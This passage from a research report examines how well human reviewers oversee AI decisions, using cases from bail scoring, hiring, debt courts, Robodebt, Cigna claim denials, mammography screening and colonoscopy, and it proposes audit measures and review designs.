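Overrides can also change who benefits from a decision. Alex Albright's 2019 study *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, as summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, examined bail decisions in Kentucky. After the state introduced risk scores, the gap between the jailing rates of Black and white defendants grew, because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants and because judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely.

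The second reason can widen the gap even if each judge treats everyone alike. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 white and 100 Black defendants. One judge sees 80 of the white defendants and 20 of the Black ones, and follows 90% of the recommendations for both groups. Another sees the remaining 20 white and 80 Black defendants, and follows 60% for both groups. Together they release 84 of the white defendants and 66 of the Black ones. An auditor who examined one judge at a time would miss this gap.

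Review doesn't always have this effect. In Allegheny County, after the county adopted the tool, the share of reports that led to an investigation fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children.

Reviewers may also correct errors mainly in one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research from Maryland, where people had made mistakes in calculating recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to go along with ones that were too low for violent offences. Allegheny's call workers were better at correcting scores that were too low. An overall correction rate would not show which kind of error gets through, and that matters a lot to a defendant or a child.

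### The applicants at the bottom of the list

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found a similar imbalance in recruitment. For *Recruitment rewired*, it spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about the automated tools they use to score applicants. Most thought the tools only supported their decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who would go through to the next stage. The ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

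In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can open each candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The successful candidates get a real review, while the software has in effect rejected the reds.

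This is a sensible way for a busy manager to fill a vacancy. One company in the ICO's *Key findings* gets about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. Spending five minutes on each would take 833 hours, about 104 working days. If plenty of good applicants are rated green, the company loses little by overlooking a good one rated red. But that applicant loses a chance at the job, and nobody at the company finds out that the score was wrong.

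The findings are good evidence of how managers divide their attention. But the regulator didn't audit the employers or examine whom they hired, so the findings don't show how many suitable people the tools rejected. The employers also volunteered to talk to the regulator, so they may be more careful than most.

The findings cast doubt on what organisations report about themselves. In a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight at all. Many of the employers in the recruitment review could also have truthfully said that they checked AI outputs.

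### Four minutes for a debt case

The most encouraging evidence from 2026 is an experiment with real court files. When someone in California doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win without a trial. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County gets as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. Its attorneys have to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements, and they spend an average of about four minutes on it.

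In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) first re-examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that the court should have refused 4% outright, for instance because the company had sued too late. In another 10%, the company had asked for too much money, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before judgment.

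They then built an assistant that reads the files and proposes whether a case meets each requirement. Each proposal comes with quotations, which the reviewer can see highlighted in the original documents. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, and the researchers randomly chose who would have the assistant. Those who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, a relative gain of 6%, and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement.

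The students with the assistant also did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and suing in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
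| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

These gains over the assistant are small and could be chance. Still, the assistant was better than the students at every requirement, and in Campagner and colleagues' datasets, doctors made an AI's results worse when it was better than they were. The students mostly didn't make the assistant's results worse, and they caught most of its mistakes. The quotations probably helped, since checking a date in a highlighted sentence is much quicker than finding it in 55 pages. A doctor who disagrees with an AI about a scan has nothing as simple to check.

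The cases contained few serious defects. When a case asked for too much money, students working alone noticed the problem in 11 of 18 reviews, and students with the assistant noticed it in 17 of 18. When the court should have refused the case, students alone noticed in 8 of 11 reviews, and students with the assistant in 9 of 11.

The students also had better conditions than the court's attorneys, with up to ten minutes per case and a checklist. Even without the assistant, they rejected more bad cases than the court had. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six that it should have refused. A checklist and more time might therefore achieve some of the improvement without AI. Experienced attorneys with four minutes per case might also use the assistant differently. Worledge and colleagues say the next step is a more realistic test.

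### What the better cases have in common

Call workers in Allegheny County could check the AI's output against correct records and the caller's account, and students in the Los Angeles experiment could check it against the original filings. By contrast, Michigan's investigators often had the same quarterly wage figures as the software and the same rules for interpreting them. But access to information isn't enough. The British hiring managers could have opened every candidate's answers and often didn't.

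Reviewers' authority depends on more than the formal rules. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline a mandatory investigation, but they still declined about a third. Michigan's consultants proposed a similar approval step as part of a plan to make staff less reluctant to find fraud. In Poland, staff had the right to override but were afraid to use it. How managers respond to an override seems to matter more than whether it needs approval.

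Lack of time is the most consistent problem across the Polish job centres, the hiring managers' habits and the Los Angeles court. But none of these studies varied how much time real staff had, so we can't say how many more errors they would have caught with twice as long.

Feedback was poor almost everywhere. Allegheny County learns what its investigations find, but not what investigating the reports that workers declined would have found. An employer sees how its recruits turn out, but not which rejected applicants would have done well. Only 6% of people sued over debts in Los Angeles respond, and many claimants in Michigan learned about their fraud findings after the deadline to appeal. Since no organisation here gave its reviewers full feedback, this evidence can't show how much full feedback would help.

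These are also only a few cases, and they differ in many other ways. For example, the tool in Allegheny County gave a score, while MiDAS gave a verdict. Independent information and real authority plausibly explain much of the difference in results, but nobody has tested this by changing one condition at a time in a working office.

### The figures organisations would have to publish

An organisation could answer most of these questions about its own reviewers by having independent assessors re-examine some of its decisions without telling them what the AI or the reviewer had decided.

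Suppose the claims office handles 20,000 claims in a month, and its reviewers override 600 of the AI's proposals. Assessors re-examine a random 300 of the overrides and find that 180 corrected an error and 120 replaced a correct proposal with a wrong one. Over the whole month, that means about 360 corrections and 240 new errors, so the reviewers removed about 120 more errors than they added. The test takes fairly little work because assessors only need to check overrides.

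To find the correction rate, the assessors also have to look at claims that reviewers approved unchanged. If they check 970 of the 19,400 approvals and find 29 mistakes, reviewers missed about 580 errors that month. The AI therefore made about 940 errors, and the reviewers corrected 38% of them. With a sample this size, the true rate could be between roughly 31% and 49%.

Outsiders would need the organisation to publish:

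- how many proposals of each kind the AI made, and how many of them reviewers changed in each direction;
- what the assessors found in random samples of both overrides and approvals;
- what reviewers could see besides the AI's output, and how long they spent on each case;
- how the results differed between groups of people and between reviewers.

The first item should include accusations that reviewers dismissed, which are missing from Michigan's figures. Assessors can't look up the right answer for predictions such as VioGén's, so the police would have to publish what happened to women at each score, with and without an override, and what protection those women received.

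Companies rarely publish details of how their staff review AI decisions. Researchers at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, in *AI under supervision* (2024), found it hard to get detailed information about the people who review credit decisions, because lenders want to protect their methods from competitors and from anyone who might exploit a weakness. That is a fair reason to keep a scoring formula secret, but lenders could still publish how often reviewers correct decisions, since that rate would tell a competitor almost nothing about how the formula works.

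## What happens when fewer people review more decisions

Reviewers in many workplaces already have too little time, and they have even less when an organisation uses AI to handle more work with fewer people. Simple arithmetic for the claims office shows how much difference this can make.

### Five reviewers, then two

Suppose the office's five reviewers each work seven hours a day, not counting breaks. That gives them 2.1 minutes for each of the day's 1,000 claims. A proper check takes two minutes, so they have just enough time to check every claim. The AI gets 10% of its proposals wrong, and reviewers correct half of the wrong proposals they check.

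The insurer then buys a rival, which triples the number of claims, and cuts the team to two reviewers. They have 840 minutes for 3,000 claims, or about 17 seconds per claim. They can properly check 420 claims, which is 14%. The middle column shows what would have happened if the insurer had hired enough reviewers to keep up.

| | Before | More claims, all checked | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a day | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
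| Reviewers | 5 | 15 | 2 |
| Time per claim | 2.1 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 17 seconds |
| Wrong proposals | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong proposals that reviewers check | 100 | 300 | 42 |
| Errors corrected | 50 | 150 | 21 |
| Errors missed | 50 | 150 | 279 |

The office misses 229 more errors a day. The extra claims account for 100 of these and thinner review for 129. For every 1,000 claims, the office now misses 93 errors instead of 50, which is close to the 100 it would miss with no reviewers.

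The cut would be easier to defend if the AI had also improved. If its error rate had fallen from 10% to 1.8%, the two reviewers would miss about 50 errors a day, as many as the five did before. But if reviewers also wrongly changed 2% of correct proposals, they would introduce more errors than they corrected at that rate, and checking less would reduce errors. The insurer therefore needs to know the AI's error rate before it cuts staff.

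### What to do with 17 seconds

If the two reviewers check every claim properly, 2,580 claims a day go unanswered. After a week, nearly 13,000 customers are waiting, and a manager will want the queue cleared. The quickest way to clear it is to approve everything. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that when people can easily produce more material, review becomes a formality once the volume persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. It recommends limiting how much material goes to reviewers. An insurer can't limit how many pipes burst, so a claims office that followed this advice would have to make customers wait or pay some claims unchecked.

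The reviewers could instead skim every claim, spending 17 seconds on each. This might correct more than the 7% of errors corrected by checking 14% of claims at random, because some errors are obvious, such as a payment of $40,000 for spoiled food. But hasty reviewers may also change proposals that were correct. If they wrongly changed 1% of the 2,700 correct proposals, they would add 27 errors a day.

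The one big advantage of random checks is that they can reveal a common cause of mistakes. If reviewers find that the AI misreads one builder's invoices, the office can fix this for every claim. But a rare, serious mistake has an 86% chance of going out unexamined.

The office could also have software choose the 420 claims. Even if the software picked out all 300 wrong proposals, the reviewers would still miss 150, because they correct only half of the errors they check. *Flow-by-Flow* also describes a dilemma in choosing what to review, because an AI that does the sorting may make the same kind of mistake that review is supposed to catch, while people who do it use up the time that sorting was meant to save.

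A smaller team also has fewer second opinions. If two reviewers each caught half of the errors independently, together they would catch three-quarters. The real gain would usually be smaller, because many of the same errors would be hard for both to spot. An overloaded team has little time for even a short conversation about a puzzling claim, since two people could do five proper checks in the five minutes they spend talking.

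There are also fewer people to notice that a rule is wrong and object to it. Those who remain have just seen colleagues lose their jobs, which may make them less willing to complain.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed most human checks and greatly increased the number of cases. Before the scheme, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the welfare department compared recipients' declared income with their tax records each year and picked out about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the discrepancy, the officer required employers to provide more detailed pay information. The department demanded money only after these checks.

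Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove a discrepancy themselves. The department planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and wanted to reduce or, preferably, "obviate" human involvement on its side. It left the compliance division's phone number off its letters so that people would respond online. In September 2016 it began sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

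Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. When someone didn't respond, the system calculated a debt from their average income. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those in the online scheme. The Australian government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

More staff would not have prevented this if they had followed the same averaging rule, as Michigan's investigators did. The officers had been useful because they phoned people and asked employers for better records. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Robodebt Royal Commission's finding that the automated system had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". The commission recommended putting people back at particular points, such as having staff contact a recipient before removing a note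 that marks them as vulnerable.

The larger caseload probably also contained weaker cases. The commission thought the 20,000 files already reviewed for each year probably accounted for most of the overpaid money. The claims office calculation assumes that the AI's error rate stays at 10% as claims triple, which may be too optimistic if the new claims are a kind it handles badly.

Colleen Taylor warned the head of her department in 2017, and other officials objected too. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director, Tenille Collins, who had reservations in 2014 about the lack of testing. Other public servants told the commission that they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left. Members of the appeals tribunal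 also rejected debts based on averaging, but the department corrected only those cases and kept using the method. Cutting staff removes people who might object, but keeping them does little good if managers won't listen.

The scheme didn't even save as much work as planned, because the online system failed so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

### Cigna's batches

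ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm compared each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepted it, and sent mismatches to a doctor for refusal. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. Every month, the doctors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

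Reviewing 300,000 refusals takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 20,000 hours at four minutes each, enough to keep more than 60 doctors busy full-time for two months. Cigna listed four minutes as the time for a different task, deciding whether to approve expensive treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica article republished by the campaign group PNHP. Some of the company's doctors complained that even four minutes was too short to do a good job. Alan Muney, who led the team that created the batch system, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

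Batch review made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse some claims that it had previously paid without review. Processing a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014, for example, it was paying for a certain nerve test every time without looking at the patient's file. It estimated that adding the test to its list would let it refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

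Some of those refusals may have been correct, since patients do have unnecessary tests. ProPublica's figures show how little time the doctors spent, but not how many refusals were wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, but we can't tell from that how many had a good case. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 blood test Cigna had refused to cover, kept appealing until an outside reviewer found in his favour, seven months after the test.

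Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that it let doctors reject claims without examining them.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, including an outage of about six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, notes that the company had laid off about 14,000 corporate employees the previous October and another 16,000 in January.

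There is some reason to suspect a connection. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that several engineers said their teams faced more urgent incidents each day because of job cuts. A briefing note for a meeting about the outages listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a "trend of incidents". Roytburg reports that this reference disappeared from the note before the meeting.

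Amazon disputes that the job cuts led to more outages. In its public reply, Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, although the Financial Times and Wharton reported that senior engineers now had to approve AI-assisted changes.

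The outages came after the layoffs, but that doesn't show that the layoffs caused them. Amazon was also adopting new AI tools at the time, and large websites sometimes fail anyway. The company could investigate this by comparing teams that lost many engineers with similar teams that lost few, and counting the serious incidents per 1,000 code changes in each.

Someone has to keep wiki pages like the outdated one correct, and managers may not count that work as anyone's job. But nobody has reported whether the people who knew that page was wrong had left.

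### Fewer readings, more cancers found

The best evidence that an organisation can safely reduce human review comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*).

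This reduced the number of readings by about 44%, which implies that roughly one scan in eight still had two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results after two years of follow-up. The table's first row comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
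|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancers that appear between screenings, called interval cancers, are the best sign of what the readers missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. That difference could easily be chance, since the results are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did.

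The higher share of cancers found is also encouraging, but some of the additional cancers might never have harmed anyone. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial didn't measure how often that was the case, or deaths from breast cancer.

The design probably held up mainly because a radiologist still read every scan. The trial removed only the second reading, mostly for scans where it was least likely to find anything. In a retrospective study, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45% of interval cancers, so its sorting was far from perfect. Still, a radiologist read even the scans that the AI wrongly scored low. This partly answers the dilemma in *Flow-by-Flow*, because an AI's sorting mistakes can do little harm if a person still checks the cases it scores as low-risk.

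The radiologists also had the AI's marks to help them. Wrong suggestions misled radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, but in MASAI any such harm was evidently smaller than the benefit.

The claims office made a much larger cut than this, from 15 reviewers to two. It would need 29 reviewers to have two people check each of 3,000 claims, or about 16 if it copied MASAI and gave a second check only to the riskiest eighth. The trial therefore supports a cut from 29 reviewers to about 16, but provides little evidence about the cut the office made.

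An office also can't assume that a sorting rule will work as well somewhere new. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation, using the AI in place of the second reader cut reading time by 32% and found 17.7% more cancers. But when 12 sites ran the system on new patients, without letting it affect their care, the researchers had to recalibrate its threshold because the data had changed.

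### One pilot at the controls

Airliner manufacturers have proposed that one pilot could fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, commissioned a study of the idea, *D-9 Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, in which Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The study did not show that the arrangement would be dangerous, and the manufacturers had not shared details of all the technology they planned to use.

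A second pilot most obviously contributes by catching mistakes. In one simulator experiment, a pilot flying alone during a medical emergency chose the wrong airport for an emergency landing. No one noticed the error until the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could fully replace this cross-check. A pilot flying alone can check their own work but may repeat the same mistake while checking.

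A second pilot also notices when the first is unwell. In an older simulation of subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took an average of a minute and a half to notice. Rutten and colleagues found no monitoring device that could detect incapacitation as well as a person. Fatigue is more common than incapacitation. In a separate simulator experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

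The sleeping pilot can't help right away, since grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. Crews also found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. A claims office that keeps an expert "on call" would have a milder version of this problem, because the expert would have to catch up on the file before helping.

Not all the results favoured having two pilots on duty throughout. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a period with one pilot flying. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, so this didn't test a pilot who was alone. The experiments were also small, and the wrong-airport error happened only once.

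EASA now wants manufacturers to develop the new cockpit technology and prove its benefits with two pilots still on duty before anyone considers flying with fewer. Before letting three of its five reviewers go, an insurer could similarly measure how its AI performs and learn what the reviewers have been correcting.

### Losing the ability to check

Missed errors can rise on the day a company cuts its staff, but deskilling is slower. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use it to look for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can become cancer. A 2025 study followed 19 doctors in Poland whose clinics had started using AI to highlight possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that these doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards.

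That is a large fall, but the study only compared the periods before and after. It had no similar group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

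| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the benefit to last, but found no significant difference between the first and last periods for either group. Adjusting for the change in patients between those periods removed almost all of the inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement to 36.3%.

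The Norwegian trial is large enough that its results conflict with the Polish study's. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 27%. The Norwegian results are consistent with no fall, or with a fall of up to 24% in the odds for experienced doctors and 21% for inexperienced ones.

However, the two studies didn't measure quite the same thing. In an earlier trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI mainly helped doctors find small adenomas, including those of 5 mm or less. Doctors could get worse at spotting the smallest growths without this showing up in the Norwegian figures. Most of the Norwegian doctors had also used AI for only about 100 to 300 colonoscopies, which may be too few for them to lose a skill.

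So it isn't clear that a few months of AI assistance makes doctors worse at this task. Claims reviewers could be at greater risk of losing skill, because a doctor with AI still has to search the bowel, while a reviewer starts with a finished answer. Bainbridge worried about people who spend years only monitoring, and neither study lasted long enough to test that.

Some evidence also suggests that people can learn well with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies. They studied only six doctors, though, and used existing records rather than assigning the training at random.

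*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends reserving a proportion of decisions for people so they keep the skills they need for oversight. Two reviewers with 3,000 claims a day would have little time for this. If each spent half an hour a day deciding claims unaided, they would properly check 30 fewer of the AI's proposals.

### Where the next reviewers come from

Even if experienced reviewers keep their skills, they eventually leave. Their replacements often learn the job by handling simple claims, which are the easiest to automate. A company that stops hiring juniors saves money immediately but may not notice the resulting shortage of reviewers for years.

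Suppose a clerk needs three years of practice to become a reviewer, and one of the office's five reviewers leaves each year. The office has been hiring enough juniors to replace those who leave. It stops hiring at the start of 2027, but the clerks it hired in 2024, 2025 and 2026 still become reviewers in 2027, 2028 and 2029. In 2030 no new reviewer is ready, and the team falls to four. If the office starts hiring again that year, the first new reviewer won't be ready until 2033, and by then the team is down to two.

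The office could recruit experienced people from other insurers, much as Ford hired some of its veteran engineers from suppliers. But if every insurer stops training juniors, there will be fewer experienced people to recruit. Each insurer also has less reason to pay for training if a competitor can hire the trainee afterwards.

Some companies are increasing their junior hiring. According to *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026), IBM announced in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, including for jobs that people say AI can do. Automation therefore doesn't force a company to stop hiring juniors, but we can't tell from an announcement whether they will learn enough to check the AI.

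The office may also need fewer reviewers in the future if the AI keeps improving, which is a reason to hire fewer juniors. But doing so is risky if the company can't measure how often the AI is wrong. If juniors never assess a claim without the AI, the office would end up with nobody who could measure this.

### Comparing staffing with audited errors

Companies can easily misjudge how many people they still need. Illingworth writes that Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs in 2025, saying that an AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But the bank was also offering overtime, and team leaders had to help answer calls. It later cancelled the cuts and admitted that its assessment was wrong.

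An insurer with many offices could test how staff cuts affect review by randomly choosing which offices make the cuts first. The others would keep their staff for at least six months, and both groups would use the same AI and handle a similar mix of claims. Independent assessors would then re-examine a random sample of decisions from each office without knowing how many reviewers it had.

The insurer should also let the number of claims grow at some offices without cutting staff, and keep it steady at some offices that do cut staff. Otherwise it couldn't separate the effect of more claims from the effect of fewer reviewers. Among the offices with fewer reviewers, some should check claims chosen at random and others should check those the AI rates riskiest. Each office should log how long reviewers spend on a claim and how long claims wait in the queue, both of which *Risks and Controls for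 Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking.

If the share of wrong decisions rose from 5% to 9.3%, as in the claims office, assessors would need about 560 decisions from each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 5% to 6%, they would need about 8,200 from each. Both numbers would be higher if error rates varied a lot between offices.

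If errors didn't rise after the cuts, the reviewers who left had probably been correcting few errors, or introducing about as many as they corrected. If errors rose only at offices that picked decisions to check at random, improving how those offices pick them might be cheaper than rehiring. A rise at every office with fewer reviewers would suggest that the company had cut too many reviewers for the AI it was using.

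Six months would be too short to detect deskilling, so every year the insurer would have to give reviewers and new clerks a set of claims to decide without AI. In an office that needs three years to train a reviewer, clerks who start in 2027 won't be checking the AI's work until 2030.

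## What makes human review work, and how to test it

Reviewers may miss errors because people are bad at this kind of checking, or because their employers have arranged it badly. Experiments that change only the arrangement help separate these explanations. They suggest that the arrangement matters a lot, although people still missed many errors under the best arrangements.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

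A reviewer who sees the AI's suggestion first may never form an opinion of their own. An office can prevent this by hiding the suggestion until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of delaying the suggestion. They asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, a task that a simulated AI got wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

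| | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion behind an obstacle | 27% | 57% |

The obstacles more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that overall accuracy barely changed because people also relied less on the AI when it was right. With an AI that is wrong only 5% of the time, that loss could outweigh the gain. The three obstacles did not differ significantly, so deciding first was no better than a forced wait. People also tended to like and trust the AI less in the designs where they handled its errors better.

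Later results are mixed. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants' guilt from witness statements. Wrong advice from an AI harmed their judgements more when they saw it before judging for themselves. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three interventions of this kind failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

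The main drawback of having reviewers decide claims unaided is the time it takes, since they have to do the whole job. If each claim takes ten minutes, 50 claims a day would use more than eight of the 35 hours the five reviewers have between them. It therefore makes sense to use a random sample of claims. This would also keep reviewers in practice and show how well they decide without the AI.

An easier option is to ask reviewers a question about the AI's reasoning. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Prompting them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to their mental effort. Participants thought it was more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step in the plan changed. Using both prompts may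 be no better than using one, or even worse. Someone reviewing a water damage claim could be asked which rooms the AI assumes the water reached.

### Sending people the right cases

Reviewers would have more time per claim if they saw only the claims where they were likely to improve on the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had more success with this approach than Xu and colleagues did. An AI with a search engine checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, and people recruited online checked the same sentences. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority answer from several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

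This worked partly because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, which was often not true in Xu and colleagues' experiment. People could also look things up online. But the published figures imply that about 125 of the AI's 236 mistakes were in sentences it was confident about, so no person would have seen them. Jain and colleagues also chose a confidence threshold that worked well on these sentences, and it might do slightly worse on new ones.

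Some errors leave no trace in the file, so even a very good AI would miss them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses a simulation to explore this problem in SNAP, the American food benefit programme. The errors come from real audits, but Chohlas-Wood had to assume how well an AI would find them and how often reviewers would correct them.

We know about these errors because state auditors pick households at random, re-examine their files, interview them again and collect new information. Chohlas-Wood assumed that an AI could flag a wage that a caseworker had miscopied from a payslip, but not income from a job the applicant never mentioned. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits. The simulation covered 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, D.C.) that started at or above this rate.

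| What reviewers check | Jurisdictions that get below 6% |
|---|---|
| Only the AI's flags | 19 |
| Cases that a statistical model rates as riskiest | 25 |
| The AI's flags first, then risky cases without flags | 26 |

In Massachusetts, reviewers who checked only flags ran out of errors the AI could detect while the state was still above 6%. Flags were still useful, because risk-based review alone typically cost about seven times as much as combining it with flags. The figure of 19 depends heavily on which errors an AI can detect, and ranged from 14 to 27 under other assumptions.

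A claims office that checked only flagged claims would have the same problem with the burst pipe, since the form looks complete. Worse, it would never learn about such errors, because it wouldn't look at the claims that contain them. It should reserve some of its reviewers' time for claims chosen at random, and phone those claimants.

### Showing evidence

Jain and colleagues also tested what to show people who check the difficult sentences. Individual accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3% when people saw the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its verdict. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. With quotations alone, they improved when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong. Taking the majority answer from people who had this help raised accuracy over all 1,918 sentences to 91.3%.

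When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were with no help. An office would therefore have to keep testing what it shows reviewers as they gain experience.

Another option is to show arguments for and against several answers. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to report illegal social media posts and choose the law each post broke. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 46% for those who saw a single recommendation and a reason for it. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse (82% compared with 86.7%), though the difference could be due to chance. They also took longer (a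 median of 236 seconds compared with 204) and didn't write better reasons for their reports.

If the small loss is real, arguments on both sides improve accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. An insurer whose AI is wrong less often than that might do better to use such arguments only for disputed claims.

In Jain and colleagues' experiment, seeing the AI argue both sides did not make people more accurate than they were without help. Sekwenz and colleagues compared arguments on both sides with a single recommendation instead, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Arguments on both sides can stop people from following a bad recommendation even if they tell people nothing new.

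Evidence helps most when it makes checking easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. This fits the Los Angeles court experiment, in which law students could see the relevant sentence highlighted in the original document. But the AI may not select a document that proves it wrong, so reviewers also need access to the full file.

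### Splitting the task

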